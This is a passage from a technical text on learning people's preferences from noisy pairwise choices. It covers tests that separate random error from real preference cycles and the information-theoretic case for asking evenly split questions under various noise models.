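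Raw counts of cycles also need care because a single error can create one cycle or many. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a list of 102 items and a person whose answers follow a perfect ordering with one exception. If the person puts the last item above the first, that answer creates 100 cycles. If they instead put an item above the one two places ahead of it, that answer creates one cycle. Triples that share a pair also share any error on that pair, so the number of cycles varies much more from person to person than it would if the triples were independent.

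### Looking for the same cycle again

Checking whether the same cycle recurs separates random error from real cycles much better than counting cycles does. At a flip rate ε of 0.10, a person whose true order is A, B, C gives the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in 8.1% of rounds, and in both of two rounds only 0.7% of the time. Someone who really has that cyclic preference gives it in 73% of rounds, and in both of two rounds 53% of the time. Each appearance of the cycle multiplies the odds that it is real by (1 − ε)/ε, or nine here. If one person in 30 has a real cycle, someone who gives the same cycle in both of two rounds has about a 73% chance of being such a person, and someone who gives it in all of three rounds has a 96% chance.

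An excess of one cycle over its reverse is weaker evidence of cyclic preferences than it looks, because random error can also produce it. If the true order is A, B, C, noise at ε = 0.10 produces one cycle nine times as often as its reverse. Researchers long treated such an excess as proof of cyclic preferences, but Birnbaum points out that unequal error rates can also produce it, as Sopher and Gigliotti showed in 1993.

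### What a real cycle does to the symmetric channel

Suppose a researcher skips these checks, and someone with a real cycle answers the three holiday questions. The best orderings agree with two of the three answers. At ε = 0.15, each of those orderings gives the three answers a probability of (1 − ε)²ε = 0.108, while coin tossing gives them 0.125. A model in which the person has a preference ordering therefore fits worse than one in which they have no preference.

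If the learner estimates the flip rate from the same answers, the best fit is ε = 1/3, where the probability rises to 4/27, or 0.148. Further rounds do not change this estimate, because each adds one contradiction in three answers, and the three orderings that run with the cycle stay tied. The learner therefore records a perfectly consistent person as someone who gets one in three answers wrong. It also gives much too little weight to answers about options the person ranks without difficulty, because each answer now shifts the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of only 2, compared with 5.7 at a flip rate of 0.15.

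Asking the same questions again exposes the mistake. This person always repeats their earlier answers, so the flip rate estimated from repeats is zero. If the flip rate were one third, their answers would agree only 56% of the time. A large gap between the flip rate estimated from repeats and the one estimated by fitting the preference model means that the model is wrong. It does not prove that there is a cycle, because a missing feature can cause the same gap.

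### Majority cycles among consistent people

Cycles can also appear in pooled answers when nobody has a cyclic preference. Imagine three people who rank the holidays without making any errors.

| | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Ben | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Chloe | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, by 2 to 1 | B, by 2 to 1 | C, by 2 to 1 |

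Each question has a two-thirds majority, and the majorities form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, in his work on voting. If a learner pools the answers and assumes that everyone shares one θ, even the best orderings contradict four answers in nine. The learner will estimate a flip rate of 0.44, close to coin tossing, although nobody made a mistake. Recruiting more people with the same mix of views makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. The researcher should therefore run the three steps separately for each person before combining anyone's answers.

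The same thing can happen within one person over time, as with the person whose ordering depends on their mood. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an academic adviser who teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, and always meets her student at the nearest of three places. Her preference is transitive on each day, but her choices over many weeks form a two-thirds cycle. The third step should therefore look for cycles within one short round of questions, not in the majority of answers across many rounds.

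### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for real cycles comes from an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which the prize shrank as the chance of winning grew. In a later version with modern prices, they ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Neighbouring gambles differ in probability by only 1/24, so a person might ignore that difference and choose the larger prize, but choose the better odds when comparing the two ends of the list. This rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, produces a cycle.

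Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices. Each of them chose between all ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. Tversky took a person's preference to be whatever they chose most often and tested weak stochastic transitivity. This condition holds if someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. He concluded that some people behave intransitively.

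Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found that only one of the violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues also objected that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong condition to test, since the adviser violates it without ever having a cyclic preference. They instead tested the triangle inequality, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, which must hold under the random preference model. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated it at least once, but only one did so by more than sampling error could explain.

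They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes, another gave all five gambles the same expected value, and the third offered goods such as film rentals and paperback books as prizes. Two of the 54 sets of results violated the inequality significantly, fewer than expected by chance at the 5% level. But both came from the same student, which would happen only about one time in 26 if they were independent false alarms. That student may well have had preferences that no mixture of orderings can describe. *Risky decision making* (2016) likewise reports that later studies did not replicate the earlier intransitive behaviour, and that few of their participants chose as lexicographic semiorders predict.

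Regenwetter and colleagues also criticize explaining cycles by random error. They note that Sopher and Gigliotti had to allow error rates above 25% to find no support for cyclic preferences. A flip rate that high is suspicious under the symmetric channel, because a real cycle pushes the estimate up to one third.

### Separating errors from changes of mind

The triangle inequality allows for changing preferences but not for errors. Birnbaum argues that people with a consistent order can therefore violate it, and people with real cycles can satisfy it. The person described above, with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30%, violates it despite having one fixed order, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. Another person might hold the cycle X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third of the time, and the order X, Y, Z the rest of the time. They would choose X over Y, Y over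 Z and X over Z two thirds of the time each. These proportions satisfy both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, even though the person has a cyclic preference two thirds of the time.

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, uses whole patterns of answers. Three questions about X, Y and Z allow eight patterns of true preference, six transitive and two cyclic. The model gives each pattern a probability and each question its own error rate. Participants answer all three questions twice in a session, which makes 64 possible combinations of answers, and the researcher finds the probabilities and error rates that best reproduce how often each combination occurred. The researcher then refits the model with the probability of each cycle fixed at zero. If the fit becomes much worse, errors and changes of mind cannot account for the cycles. The procedure extends the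 three steps above by using the repeated answers to estimate the error rates and the repeated patterns to estimate the share of real cycles.

The method's main test case is a set of gambles that Butler and Pogrebna designed in 2018. One triple was X = (15, 15, 3), Y = (10, 10, 10) and Z = (27, 5, 5). Each gamble pays one of its three prizes, in pounds, with equal probability. If the gambles are independent, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle, with X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna gave 11 such triples to 100 people, twice each.

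Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of real cycles in three of the 11 triples. These cycles ran opposite to the direction the probable-winner rule predicts, with people choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. For the triple above, 59 of the 100 participants gave this cycle the first time and 26 gave it both times, while nobody gave the probable-winner cycle twice. Error alone, even at unequal rates below one half, would not be expected to make 59% of answers cyclic. Under the model, an estimated 51% of participants truly had this cyclic preference (confidence interval 40% to 62%). Averaged over all 11 triples, the estimate was 18%.

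The 51% figure may be unreliable. The true-and-error model fitted this triple badly, and eight people who gave the cycle the first time reversed all three answers the second time, which is hard to explain as independent error. Participants also ranked the three gambles between the two rounds, which forced them to give a transitive order and may have changed some preferences. Estimated error rates ranged from 0% to 41% across the 33 questions. The margins of error were wide, but the range is further evidence against using one flip rate for every question.

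Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis largely agreed with the original results. Butler accepts that the evidence is better for cycles that run opposite to the probable-winner rule, and explains that the original study made no prediction about direction because its gambles combined features that favored cycles in both directions. Butler rejects the suggestion that cycles are merely a complication in the study of choice, arguing that a person who wants the best chance of the higher prize has good reason to choose in a cycle when facing such gambles. If so, a learner that treats the cycle as error would be correcting people who are following a sensible rule.

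### Testing the same people many times

The 2018 experiment could not show whether a few people always choose in cycles or many people sometimes do. Birnbaum gave the four triples with the most cycles to 24 students, who answered each question 60 times over 30 short online sessions. He excluded two students who answered almost at random. The other 22 had a median self-agreement rate of 90%, which by the benchmark would produce cycles in about 5% of triples.

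Seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of real cycles. One had the probable-winner cycle an estimated 95% of the time, and two others had it less often. The remaining four had the reverse cycle, between 8% and 33% of the time. For 20 of the 22, the most common pattern was still transitive.

An analysis of choice proportions can miss real cycles, as one student's choices show. In the first two triples, this student chose X over Y 45% and 40% of the time, Y over Z every time, and Z over X 33% and 38% of the time. These figures satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, so an analysis based on them would report no cycles. In the last eight sessions, however, the student gave the same cycle in all four triples without exception. The overall proportions hid this because they averaged over a change in behaviour.

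The test that Regenwetter and colleagues used assumes that repeated answers are independent. Birnbaum argues that they are not, because people are more consistent within a session than across sessions. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected in *Reply* that Birnbaum's tests of independence have unknown false-positive rates and do not replicate within the same participant. Birnbaum answers that in simulations, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 4.7%, which makes them slightly conservative. The true-and-error model also assumes independence, but between errors, and three of the 22 students violated this assumption significantly. One of them was the student with the late run of cycles, although it is hard to see how dependent errors could produce the same cycle in every triple for eight sessions.

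A larger follow-up gave the same four triples to 260 undergraduates. It allowed two error rates per question, one for each direction of preference, in case a simpler error model had created the cycles. The analysis excluded 40 people with low consistency, and the remaining 220 agreed with their own answers 84% of the time. A cycle was the most frequent pattern for eight people, only three of whom gave it more than five times in 16 opportunities. Only about 3% of participants' true preference patterns were estimated to be cyclic, compared with 14% in the study with 30 sessions and 44% in the data of Butler and Pogrebna. Part of the drop is due to selection, since the four triples were the ones that had produced the most cycles in the earlier data. Practice may also explain some of the difference between 3% and 14%, because people who see the same few gambles for two hours have time to settle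 on a rule, and some of those rules are cyclic.

### Using response times

Response times can also help tell random error from real cycles. People answer easy questions faster than hard ones and make fewer mistakes on them. If cycles were mostly errors on choices between nearly equal options, at least one of the answers in a cycle should usually be slow.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, turn this observation into a test. They assume that each pair has an underlying strength of preference, that noise varies around it with an average of zero, and that stronger momentary preferences lead to faster answers. Under these assumptions, choosing x more often than y is not enough to show a preference for x, because the noise may be skewed. A person could lean slightly towards x on most occasions but strongly enough towards y on a few to prefer y on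 average. The choices of y would then be faster. The test therefore compares how many choices of x and of y were made before each possible deadline. If there are at least as many choices of x by every deadline, and more by some, the person prefers x on average, whatever the shape of the noise.

Applying the test to each pair in a triple shows whether the underlying preferences form a cycle. Changing moods cannot produce a cycle in this test. If the person has a utility function on every occasion, the average of those functions is also a utility function, so the preferences it represents are transitive.

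The researchers applied the test to two existing experiments with lotteries. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices, and in the other, 30 people each made 200 choices inside a brain scanner.

| | Experiment with 60 people | Experiment with 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for which the test identified a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Possible cycles with every preference identified | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those that were real cycles | 19.2% | 13.8% |
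| Share of violations of weak stochastic transitivity that were real cycles | 19.2% | 39.6% |

All figures are averages across participants. The last row is the most useful for judging the channel model. Between a fifth and two fifths of the majority cycles passed the test, and the test was inconclusive for the rest. Many of the inconclusive cycles may be noise, but some may be real, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound.

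Inattention could also explain the cycles. The researchers argue that distracted people answer slowly, whereas many cycles consisted entirely of fast answers. They also found no difference between the first and second halves of the sessions, and no significant correlation between cycles and choosing plainly inferior lotteries.

Sample size is a harder problem, because the theorem concerns the true distributions of choices and response times, and the scanner experiment had only 20 answers per pair. One cycle that passed the test came from participant 27, who chose in the direction of the cycle 65%, 90% and 60% of the time. A 60% majority means 12 answers against 8, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about half the time. Brown and colleagues analysed the same experiment using choices alone. For their participant 27, apparently the same person, a mixture of transitive orderings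 was the best of the models they compared. They did not assign 16 people to a transitive model. Seven of those made choices that favoured models allowing cycles, and the choices of the other nine were inconclusive. The original study had classified 18 of the 30 participants as intransitive, using its own index.

The share of people with real cycles depends on the method, but both analyses find some, as do the experiments with repeated patterns. The researchers chose gambles that might produce cycles, so the rates are probably higher than a learner would find with ordinary options. In the cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found most often, people accepted a series of small cuts in the prize in return for small improvements in the odds, but chose the large prize at poor odds when they compared the two ends of the series. A test for cycles should therefore include some chains of options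 that differ a little at each step and a lot from end to end, and should repeat both the step-by-step and the end-to-end comparisons.

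## Why symmetric noise favours evenly split questions

Once repeated questions suggest that a person's contradictions are mostly random error, the best next question under symmetric noise is a balanced one, where the learner thinks each alternative is equally likely to be the person's true favourite. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman proved this in *Twenty Questions with Noise* (2012) for questions with two possible true answers, in a search for a hidden point. Pallone and colleagues extended the result to preference questions with any number of options.

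### How much one answer can tell

As before, the information gain is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus what would remain if it knew θ. A learner that knew θ would also know the model-consistent answer Z, and under Z-only noise θ tells it nothing more about the observed answer Y than Z does. The remaining uncertainty about Y is therefore the same whether the learner knows all of θ or only Z, and so

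information gained about θ = information gained about Z.

An answer can reveal only which of the offered options a person truly prefers, no matter how many features their weights cover. Pallone and colleagues call this the noise channel information equality.

The uncertainty about θ after a noisy answer equals the uncertainty that an error-free answer would leave, plus the learner's remaining doubt about what the error-free answer was. In the holiday example, an error-free first answer leaves 1.58 bits. A flip rate of 0.15 adds 0.61 bits of doubt about whether the person answered truly, which gives the 2.19 bits that remained after the noisy answer.

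The gain now has a short formula. Let u be the question's split. Multiplying u by the table P gives uᵀP, the learner's predicted probability of each observed answer. Let h stand for the entropy of a list of probabilities, and let h(P) be the column that holds the entropy of each row of P. The information gain is

φ(u; P) = h(uᵀP) − uᵀh(P).

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second measures how unpredictable it would be through noise alone, averaged over the options. For two options with flip rate ε, where u is now the probability that the first option is the true favourite, the formula becomes

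φ = h(u(1 − ε) + (1 − u)ε) − h(ε),

with h(p) as the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

φ depends only on the split and the noise table. The features of the options, the prior and the earlier answers affect the gain only through the split, so two questions about different holidays have the same gain if their splits match. For a given channel, the largest value of φ over all splits is the channel capacity, C, so no single question can have a larger gain.

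### Why the even split wins

The function φ is concave, which means that the gain at the average of two splits is at least the average of their gains. φ is concave because entropy is concave, the predicted answer probabilities are linear in u, and the second term of the formula is also linear in u.

With symmetric noise, swapping two options, along with their rows and columns, leaves the table the same, so φ does not change either. A 60/40 split therefore has the same gain as a 40/60 split. The even split is the average of the two, so by concavity its gain is at least as high. With three options, a 50/30/20 split has six rearrangements, all with the same gain, and their average is one third each. The same argument works for any split and any number of options, so no split has a higher gain than the even one. Unless the answers are pure chance, the even split is also the only best one.

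Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the work that founded information theory, reaches the same conclusion by another route. Under symmetric noise every row of the table has the same entropy, so the second term of φ is the same for all questions. The learner then only has to make the observed answer as unpredictable as possible. With m options, the most unpredictable answer is one in which all m replies are equally likely, and the even split produces it. The capacity is therefore

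C = log₂ m − (the entropy of one row).

For two options at a flip rate of 0.15, the capacity is 1 − 0.610 = 0.390 bits. An uneven split yields less.

| Split between two options | Gain with no errors (bits) | Gain at ε = 0.15 (bits) | Share of the maximum at ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.000 | 0.390 | 100% |
| 60/40 | 0.971 | 0.376 | 96% |
| 70/30 | 0.881 | 0.333 | 85% |
| 80/20 | 0.722 | 0.259 | 66% |
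| 90/10 | 0.469 | 0.150 | 39% |

The gain barely changes near an even split and falls quickly towards the extremes. Pallone and colleagues give bounds on the loss that apply to any split. For two options at this noise level, the loss lies between 0.42 and 2.36 times the squared distance from the even split. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences for both options. A 60/40 split has a squared distance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so its loss is between 0.008 and 0.047 bits. The true loss is 0.014 bits. For a 90/10 split, the upper bound is 0.75 bits, which exceeds the capacity and is therefore uninformative. The bounds are most useful near the even split, where they confirm that halving the imbalance cuts the loss to about a quarter. A learner can accept any question between 40/60 and 60/40 and lose at most 4% of the available information.

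The flip rate affects the information per answer far more than a slightly uneven split does. The capacity is 0.71 bits at ε = 0.05, 0.39 at 0.15, 0.28 at 0.20 and 0.03 at 0.40. Someone who repeats their own answers 90% of the time, which implies a flip rate of about 0.05, gives nearly twice as much information per answer as someone who repeats them 75% of the time.

Balanced questions are best at every flip rate ε below one half, so a learner with a wrong estimate of ε is still right to choose them. But the wrong estimate distorts the learner's posterior, so a question that looks balanced may not be.

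Wrong answers reduce the information a learner gains more than missing answers do. Suppose a person gives no reply 15% of the time, whatever their preference, and otherwise answers correctly. Jedynak and colleagues list this case, known as an erasure channel. Its capacity is 0.85 bits, compared with 0.39 when the same 15% of answers are wrong, and an even split is again best. In the symmetric channel with α = 0.7, a learner that could see which answers were random would gain 0.7 bits per two-way question on average. The actual learner gains 0.39 because it cannot tell random answers from considered ones. This is a reason to offer a "can't decide" button to people who would otherwise guess, as long as they do not press it mainly on particular kinds of question.

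### Two options or three

With three options and α = 0.7, the capacity is 0.663 bits, 70% more than for two options at the same α. Adding options always raises the capacity if α stays fixed.

However, α probably does not stay fixed as options are added. Pallone and colleagues expect the noise to grow, to the point where a person faced with too many options may give answers with no useful information. They therefore advise against using information gain under a fixed α to choose the number of options. By the formula, a three-way question matches the 0.390 bits of the two-way question if the person still names their true favourite about 69% of the time, compared with 85% for two options. Repeating questions of each length would test whether people do so, though a three-way question also takes longer to answer.

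### Why one question at a time is enough

A learner can choose its questions greedily, always asking the one with the largest immediate gain, or it can plan ahead. Planning usually helps because a question that is slightly worse now may make later questions much better. Under the channel model, however, planning cannot help if the learner can always find a question with the best split.

The proof relies on the chain rule of information, which states that the expected gain from a series of answers is the sum of the expected gains from each answer in turn. Each of these gains is at most C, whatever the earlier answers were, so no plan for K questions can gain more than K × C bits on average. A greedy learner that always finds the best split gains exactly C per question and reaches this limit.

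Jedynak and colleagues prove the two-answer case by working backwards. When one question is left, the best choice lowers the expected entropy by C, whatever the posterior is. The value of the last question therefore doesn't depend on the earlier ones, so the learner can choose the second-to-last question as if it were the last, and so on back to the first. Greedy rules are usually only approximations, and Jedynak and colleagues remark on how unusual it is for one to be optimal.

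At a flip rate of 0.15, ten questions can yield at most 3.9 bits. Each bit halves the volume of the region where θ plausibly lies, so ten answers shrink it at most about 15-fold, compared with 1,024-fold without errors. This limit is an average over possible answers, so some sets of answers can exceed it.

### Can the learner always find an even split?

The proof assumes that a question with the best split is available at every step. Pallone and colleagues show that a learner able to invent its own alternatives can always find an even split if the posterior spreads smoothly over the possible weights and the learner can vary the alternatives in every direction.

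For two options, the learner can find an evenly split question by rotating its hyperplane. Suppose the hyperplane for x against y puts 70% of the posterior on the side of the first option, x. Swapping the options reverses the hyperplane's direction, so the first option's share becomes 30%. If the learner instead rotates the direction gradually, the share changes smoothly from 70% to 30%, so it must equal 50% at some point. The learner then picks any two alternatives whose difference points in that direction. For three or more options, Pallone and colleagues divide a two-dimensional slice of the weight space into wedges of equal probability, then construct one alternative for each wedge.

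Real alternatives rarely allow an evenly split question every time. A learner that can ask only about holidays A, B and C, and wants to know only their order, has no evenly split second question. After the answer "A over B" at ε = 0.15, the probability that the person prefers B to C is 0.38, and A against C is just as unbalanced. The best available gain is 0.371 bits, slightly below the capacity of 0.390. Jedynak and colleagues warn that their argument does not easily extend to discrete targets such as these orderings.

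With a fixed set of alternatives, the greedy rule can also pick the wrong first question. Suppose a person's weights for warmth and liveliness are independent and have the same bell-shaped prior centred on zero, so each is as likely to be negative as positive. The learner can ask about only three pairs of holidays. The holidays in the first pair differ only in warmth, and those in the second differ only in liveliness. In the third pair, one holiday is both warmer and livelier by the same amount.

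All three questions are exactly balanced, so the greedy rule ranks them equally. If the learner asks about warmth and then about liveliness, the second question is still balanced, and the two answers together yield 0.780 bits at ε = 0.15. If it starts with the third pair, the answer shifts its beliefs about both weights, and each remaining question splits 67.5/32.5. The second answer then yields only 0.346 bits, for a total of 0.737. If a tiny change to the prior made the first two questions uneven, the greedy rule would always start with the third pair, which is the worse choice.

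This loss is about 6%, and it disappears if the learner can invent a new question. After starting with the third pair, the learner could ask for a choice between a warm, quiet holiday and a cool, lively one. That question is still balanced, because the first answer gives no information about which of the two weights is larger.

Greedy choice can do much worse in other problems with a fixed list of questions. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, study a learner that must identify one hypothesis from a finite set using a finite set of tests. When the tests are error-free, the greedy rule needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many tests as the best plan, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the limit is about eight times as many. Finding a plan that is reliably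 much closer to the best one is NP-hard, so probably no practical algorithm can guarantee much better results on large problems.

With noisy tests, even that guarantee fails. Golovin and colleagues treat each combination of a hypothesis and a pattern of errors as a separate possibility, so the learner only has to identify the group that contains the true one. Their example has n equally likely possibilities, and test t is positive only for possibility t. The learner only has to determine whether possibility n is the true one, which test n alone would settle. A greedy rule that tries to eliminate as much probability as possible rates all the tests equally, and may need n/2 of them on average.

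Measuring the gain only on the wanted fact does not fully solve the problem, because tests can complement each other. In the holiday example, suppose the learner only wants to know whether the two weights have the same sign. Neither the question about warmth nor the one about liveliness gives any information about this on its own, so a greedy rule gives both a value of zero, even though error-free answers to the two together would settle it. Golovin and colleagues show that such complementary tests can make this version of the greedy rule need on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best plan. They propose scoring each test by how much probability it removes from pairs of hypotheses that belong to different groups. Greedy choice by this score again comes within a logarithmic factor of the best plan.

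The optimality result assumes that the goal is to learn all of θ, that errors are independent and that any question can be asked. These failures show that each assumption matters. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) studies finite sets of tests with persistent noise, where repeating a test gives the same result. Greedy choice is provably close to the best there if the noise leaves the outcomes distinct enough, but it can fail to select informative tests otherwise. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) finds that the greedy policy for recovering a signal from a limited set of noisy measurements is also optimal only under special conditions.

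People remember their answers, so persistent errors are a realistic worry in preference learning. In the channel model with ε = 0.15, one answer to a balanced question moves the split to 85/15, and asking again yields 0.209 bits, about half as much as a new balanced question. But if the person answers from memory, the repeat yields nothing. A learner with few alternatives should therefore limit how often it repeats a question, even when the formula ranks a repeat highest.

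### Several questions at once

Planning ahead is also unnecessary when a survey must send its questions in batches. Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero (2013), in *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization*, extended the noisy search problem to several respondents who all know about the same target but have different flip rates. They compared asking the respondents one at a time, updating after each answer, with asking them all at once. On average, both methods gain the same amount of information, which equals the sum of the respondents' capacities.

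Two questions in the same batch should divide the posterior into four equal parts, one for each pair of true answers. The questions about warmth and liveliness do this, so together they reach the full 0.780 bits. In preference learning, the result applies safely to several questions for one person. Applying it to a group would mean assuming that everyone has the same θ, the assumption that produced the false flip rate of 0.44 for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

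Tsiligkaridis and colleagues also considered respondents whose flip rates are unknown. The expected gain then changes from one question to the next, and halving the posterior is no longer optimal, even when the target lies on a line. This is another reason to estimate the flip rate from repeated questions before choosing the remaining questions.

### When one answer is more reliable than the other

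The argument for even splits depends on the noise being symmetric. Suppose people choosing between an expensive holiday and a cheap one are somewhat embarrassed to choose the cheap one. Those who prefer the expensive holiday always say so, but those who prefer the cheap one say so only half the time. Engineers call this a Z-channel. Everyone who answers "cheap" prefers the cheap holiday, but so do some of the people who answer "expensive".

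Let q be the probability that the person truly prefers the cheap holiday. The learner hears "cheap" with probability q/2, and the average noise is q bits, since a person who prefers the cheap holiday answers like a fair coin. The gain is

φ = h(q/2) − q,

which is largest at q = 0.4, where it equals 0.322 bits. An even split gives 0.311 bits. The best question therefore puts slightly more probability on the option whose supporters answer reliably.

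The reason becomes clearer when the gain is broken down by true answer. For each option z, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the answers of people who truly prefer z differ from the answers the learner expects overall:

D(z) = Σ_y P(z, y) log₂(P(z, y) / v_y),

where v_y is the predicted probability of answer y. The gain φ is the average of these divergences, weighted by the split. At an even split, D is 0.415 bits for the expensive holiday and 0.208 for the cheap one, so moving some probability to the expensive holiday raises the average. As the learner does so, "expensive" becomes less surprising and its divergence falls. At q = 0.4 both divergences equal 0.322, the capacity, and no further shift helps. A general theorem that Pallone and colleagues take from the information theorist Robert Gallager describes the best split in the same way. Every option with a positive probability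 has a divergence equal to the capacity, and no other option has a larger one.

For a Z-channel whose unreliable answer is flipped with probability ε, Jedynak and colleagues give a formula for the best probability on the unreliable option. With entropy in bits, it is

u* = 1 / ((1 − ε)(1 + 2^(h(ε)/(1 − ε)))).

The best probability for the unreliable answer is 0.4 at ε = 0.5. It falls towards 1/e, about 0.37, as ε approaches one and that answer gives almost no information. *No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e* (Kumar and Manolakos, 2012) proves that for any channel with two true answers, the best split gives each answer a probability between 37% and 63%. With more answers, none should reach 63%.

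Ignoring the asymmetry loses little information. *The uniform distribution as a universal prior* (Shulman and Feder, 2004) shows that with two true answers and any fixed noise table, an even split loses at most 0.011 bits and at most 6% of the capacity. The Z-channel is the worst case. The loss for the embarrassed holidaymaker is 0.0107 bits, which is close to the limit. Someone designing two-way questions can therefore aim for an even split without knowing exactly how the noise favours one side, but the learner still needs the right noise table to update its beliefs.

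An uneven split is not always available. Pallone and colleagues point out that if the posterior is symmetric about the origin, as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero is, every hyperplane through the origin divides it exactly in half. The learner's first two-way question must then be evenly split, so a 60/40 split is impossible. In general, let δ be the smallest share of the posterior that any hyperplane through the origin can cut off. The larger share in a two-way question can take any value from 1/2 to 1 − δ, but none higher. An even split is therefore always available, and by using it the learner loses at most 0.011 bits per question when the ideal uneven split is not.

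### Using a known bias

Answers can be more informative when a person's errors are systematically biased than when they are random. Take a person who pays attention to 70% of questions and otherwise chooses an option without looking. If they choose at random, the channel is symmetric with ε = 0.15 and its capacity is 0.390 bits. If they always choose the first option, their lapses cause errors only when the second option is the true answer, and the capacity rises to 0.504 bits. With this bias, even a balanced question yields 0.493 bits.

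The advantage exists only if the learner uses the order in which the options appeared. Researchers often randomise the order to remove position bias. If the learner then ignores the order, the effective flip rate is the average, 0.15, and the information gained falls back to 0.390 bits. It is better to randomise the order, record it, and give the learner a separate noise table for each position.

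### The best split for any noise table

For other tables, Shannon derived a general formula, which requires an invertible table. It starts from the condition that all the divergences equal the capacity, and first finds the best probabilities for the observed answers:

v_y = 2^(−[P⁻¹h(P)]_y) / S,

where S is the sum of the numerators over all the answers and P⁻¹ is the inverse of the table. The capacity is log₂ S. The best split u then follows by solving uᵀP = vᵀ.

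The earlier table with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) has row entropies of 0.469 and 0.722 bits. Multiplying them by the inverse table gives 0.433 and 0.794, and raising 2 to the negative of each gives 0.741 and 0.577. These sum to 1.317, so the capacity is log₂ 1.317 = 0.398 bits. Dividing each by the sum gives the best answer probabilities, 0.562 and 0.438. Solving 0.9u + 0.2(1 − u) = 0.562 gives u = 0.518, a split of about 52/48 in favour of the more reliable answer. An even split would lose only 0.0004 bits.

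Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study the same kind of two-way channel and note that an even split is best if and only if the two answer probabilities lie equally far above and below one half. When answers are close to chance, capacity is, by their approximation, roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the two probabilities, so halving the gap means asking about four times as many questions.

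Asymmetry has a larger effect when there are three options. Shannon gives an example with one symbol that noise never affects and two that it sometimes confuses. Applied to preferences, people who like the hot holiday best always say so, while people who prefer the mild or the cool one name the other by mistake 15% of the time. The best split gives 43% to the hot holiday and 28% to each of the others, for a gain of 1.208 bits against 1.178 for an even split. If people's answers cannot distinguish the mild and cool holidays, the two act as a single option, and the best split gives half to the hot holiday and divides the other half between them in any way.

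### When a third option is worth nothing

Sometimes the best probability for an option is zero, in which case Pallone and colleagues call the channel inadmissible. This never happens with two options whose rows differ, but it can happen with three or more.

The simplest case is the earlier example, in which people who prefer the mild holiday pick hot or cool at even odds and everyone else answers truthfully. Suppose the learner gives each holiday a probability of one third. It expects to hear "hot" and "cool" equally often, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, but a third of the time the answer is a coin toss, so the gain is 0.667 bits. Now suppose the learner finds a question for which it gives the mild holiday no probability and the other two a half each. Both answers are still equally likely, but the answer is never a coin toss, so the gain is 1 bit.

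Pallone and colleagues prove that this works whenever one row of the table is a weighted average of the others. Moving that option's probability to the others in the same proportions leaves the expected answers unchanged and reduces the average noise. An invertible table rules out this exact case, but the option can still be worthless. For example, suppose people give the following answers:

| True favourite | Answers "hot" | Answers "mild" | Answers "cool" |
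|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Mild | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Cool | 10% | 10% | 80% |

This table is invertible. With half the probability on hot and half on cool, the divergence is 0.447 bits for each of those two and 0.064 for mild, so by Gallager's condition the best split gives mild no probability. The gain is 0.447 bits, compared with 0.311 for an even three-way split. If the other two rows stay the same and the rest of the mild row remains evenly divided, the best split includes the mild holiday only when the people who prefer it name it at least 40% of the time.

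Kumar and Manolakos describe this condition geometrically. Each row of the table is a point, and the capacity is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the points, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Options on the surface of the ball determine its size. The mild holiday lies close to the centre because the people who prefer it answer much like the average person.

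The even split loses 30% of the available information in this example, so the 6% limit for two-way questions does not hold for questions with more options. Before using questions with three or more options, a researcher should estimate the whole noise table and check that the best split gives every option a positive probability. If it gives any option zero probability, the learner should ask a question with fewer options, provided people answer it at least as reliably.

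## From bisection on a line to bisection of beliefs

Asking balanced questions generalises bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Preferences reduce to a single number when there are two features and the person likes both. If the weights are scaled to sum to one, that number is the share w that goes to warmth, and liveliness gets 1 − w. For example, θ = (3, 1) gives w = 0.75, and θ = (2, 3) gives w = 0.4.

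A comparison can test whether w is above any threshold t. The learner offers one holiday that is 1 − t points warmer than the other but t points less lively. The person prefers the warmer one when w(1 − t) > (1 − w)t, which simplifies to w > t.

### Classic bisection

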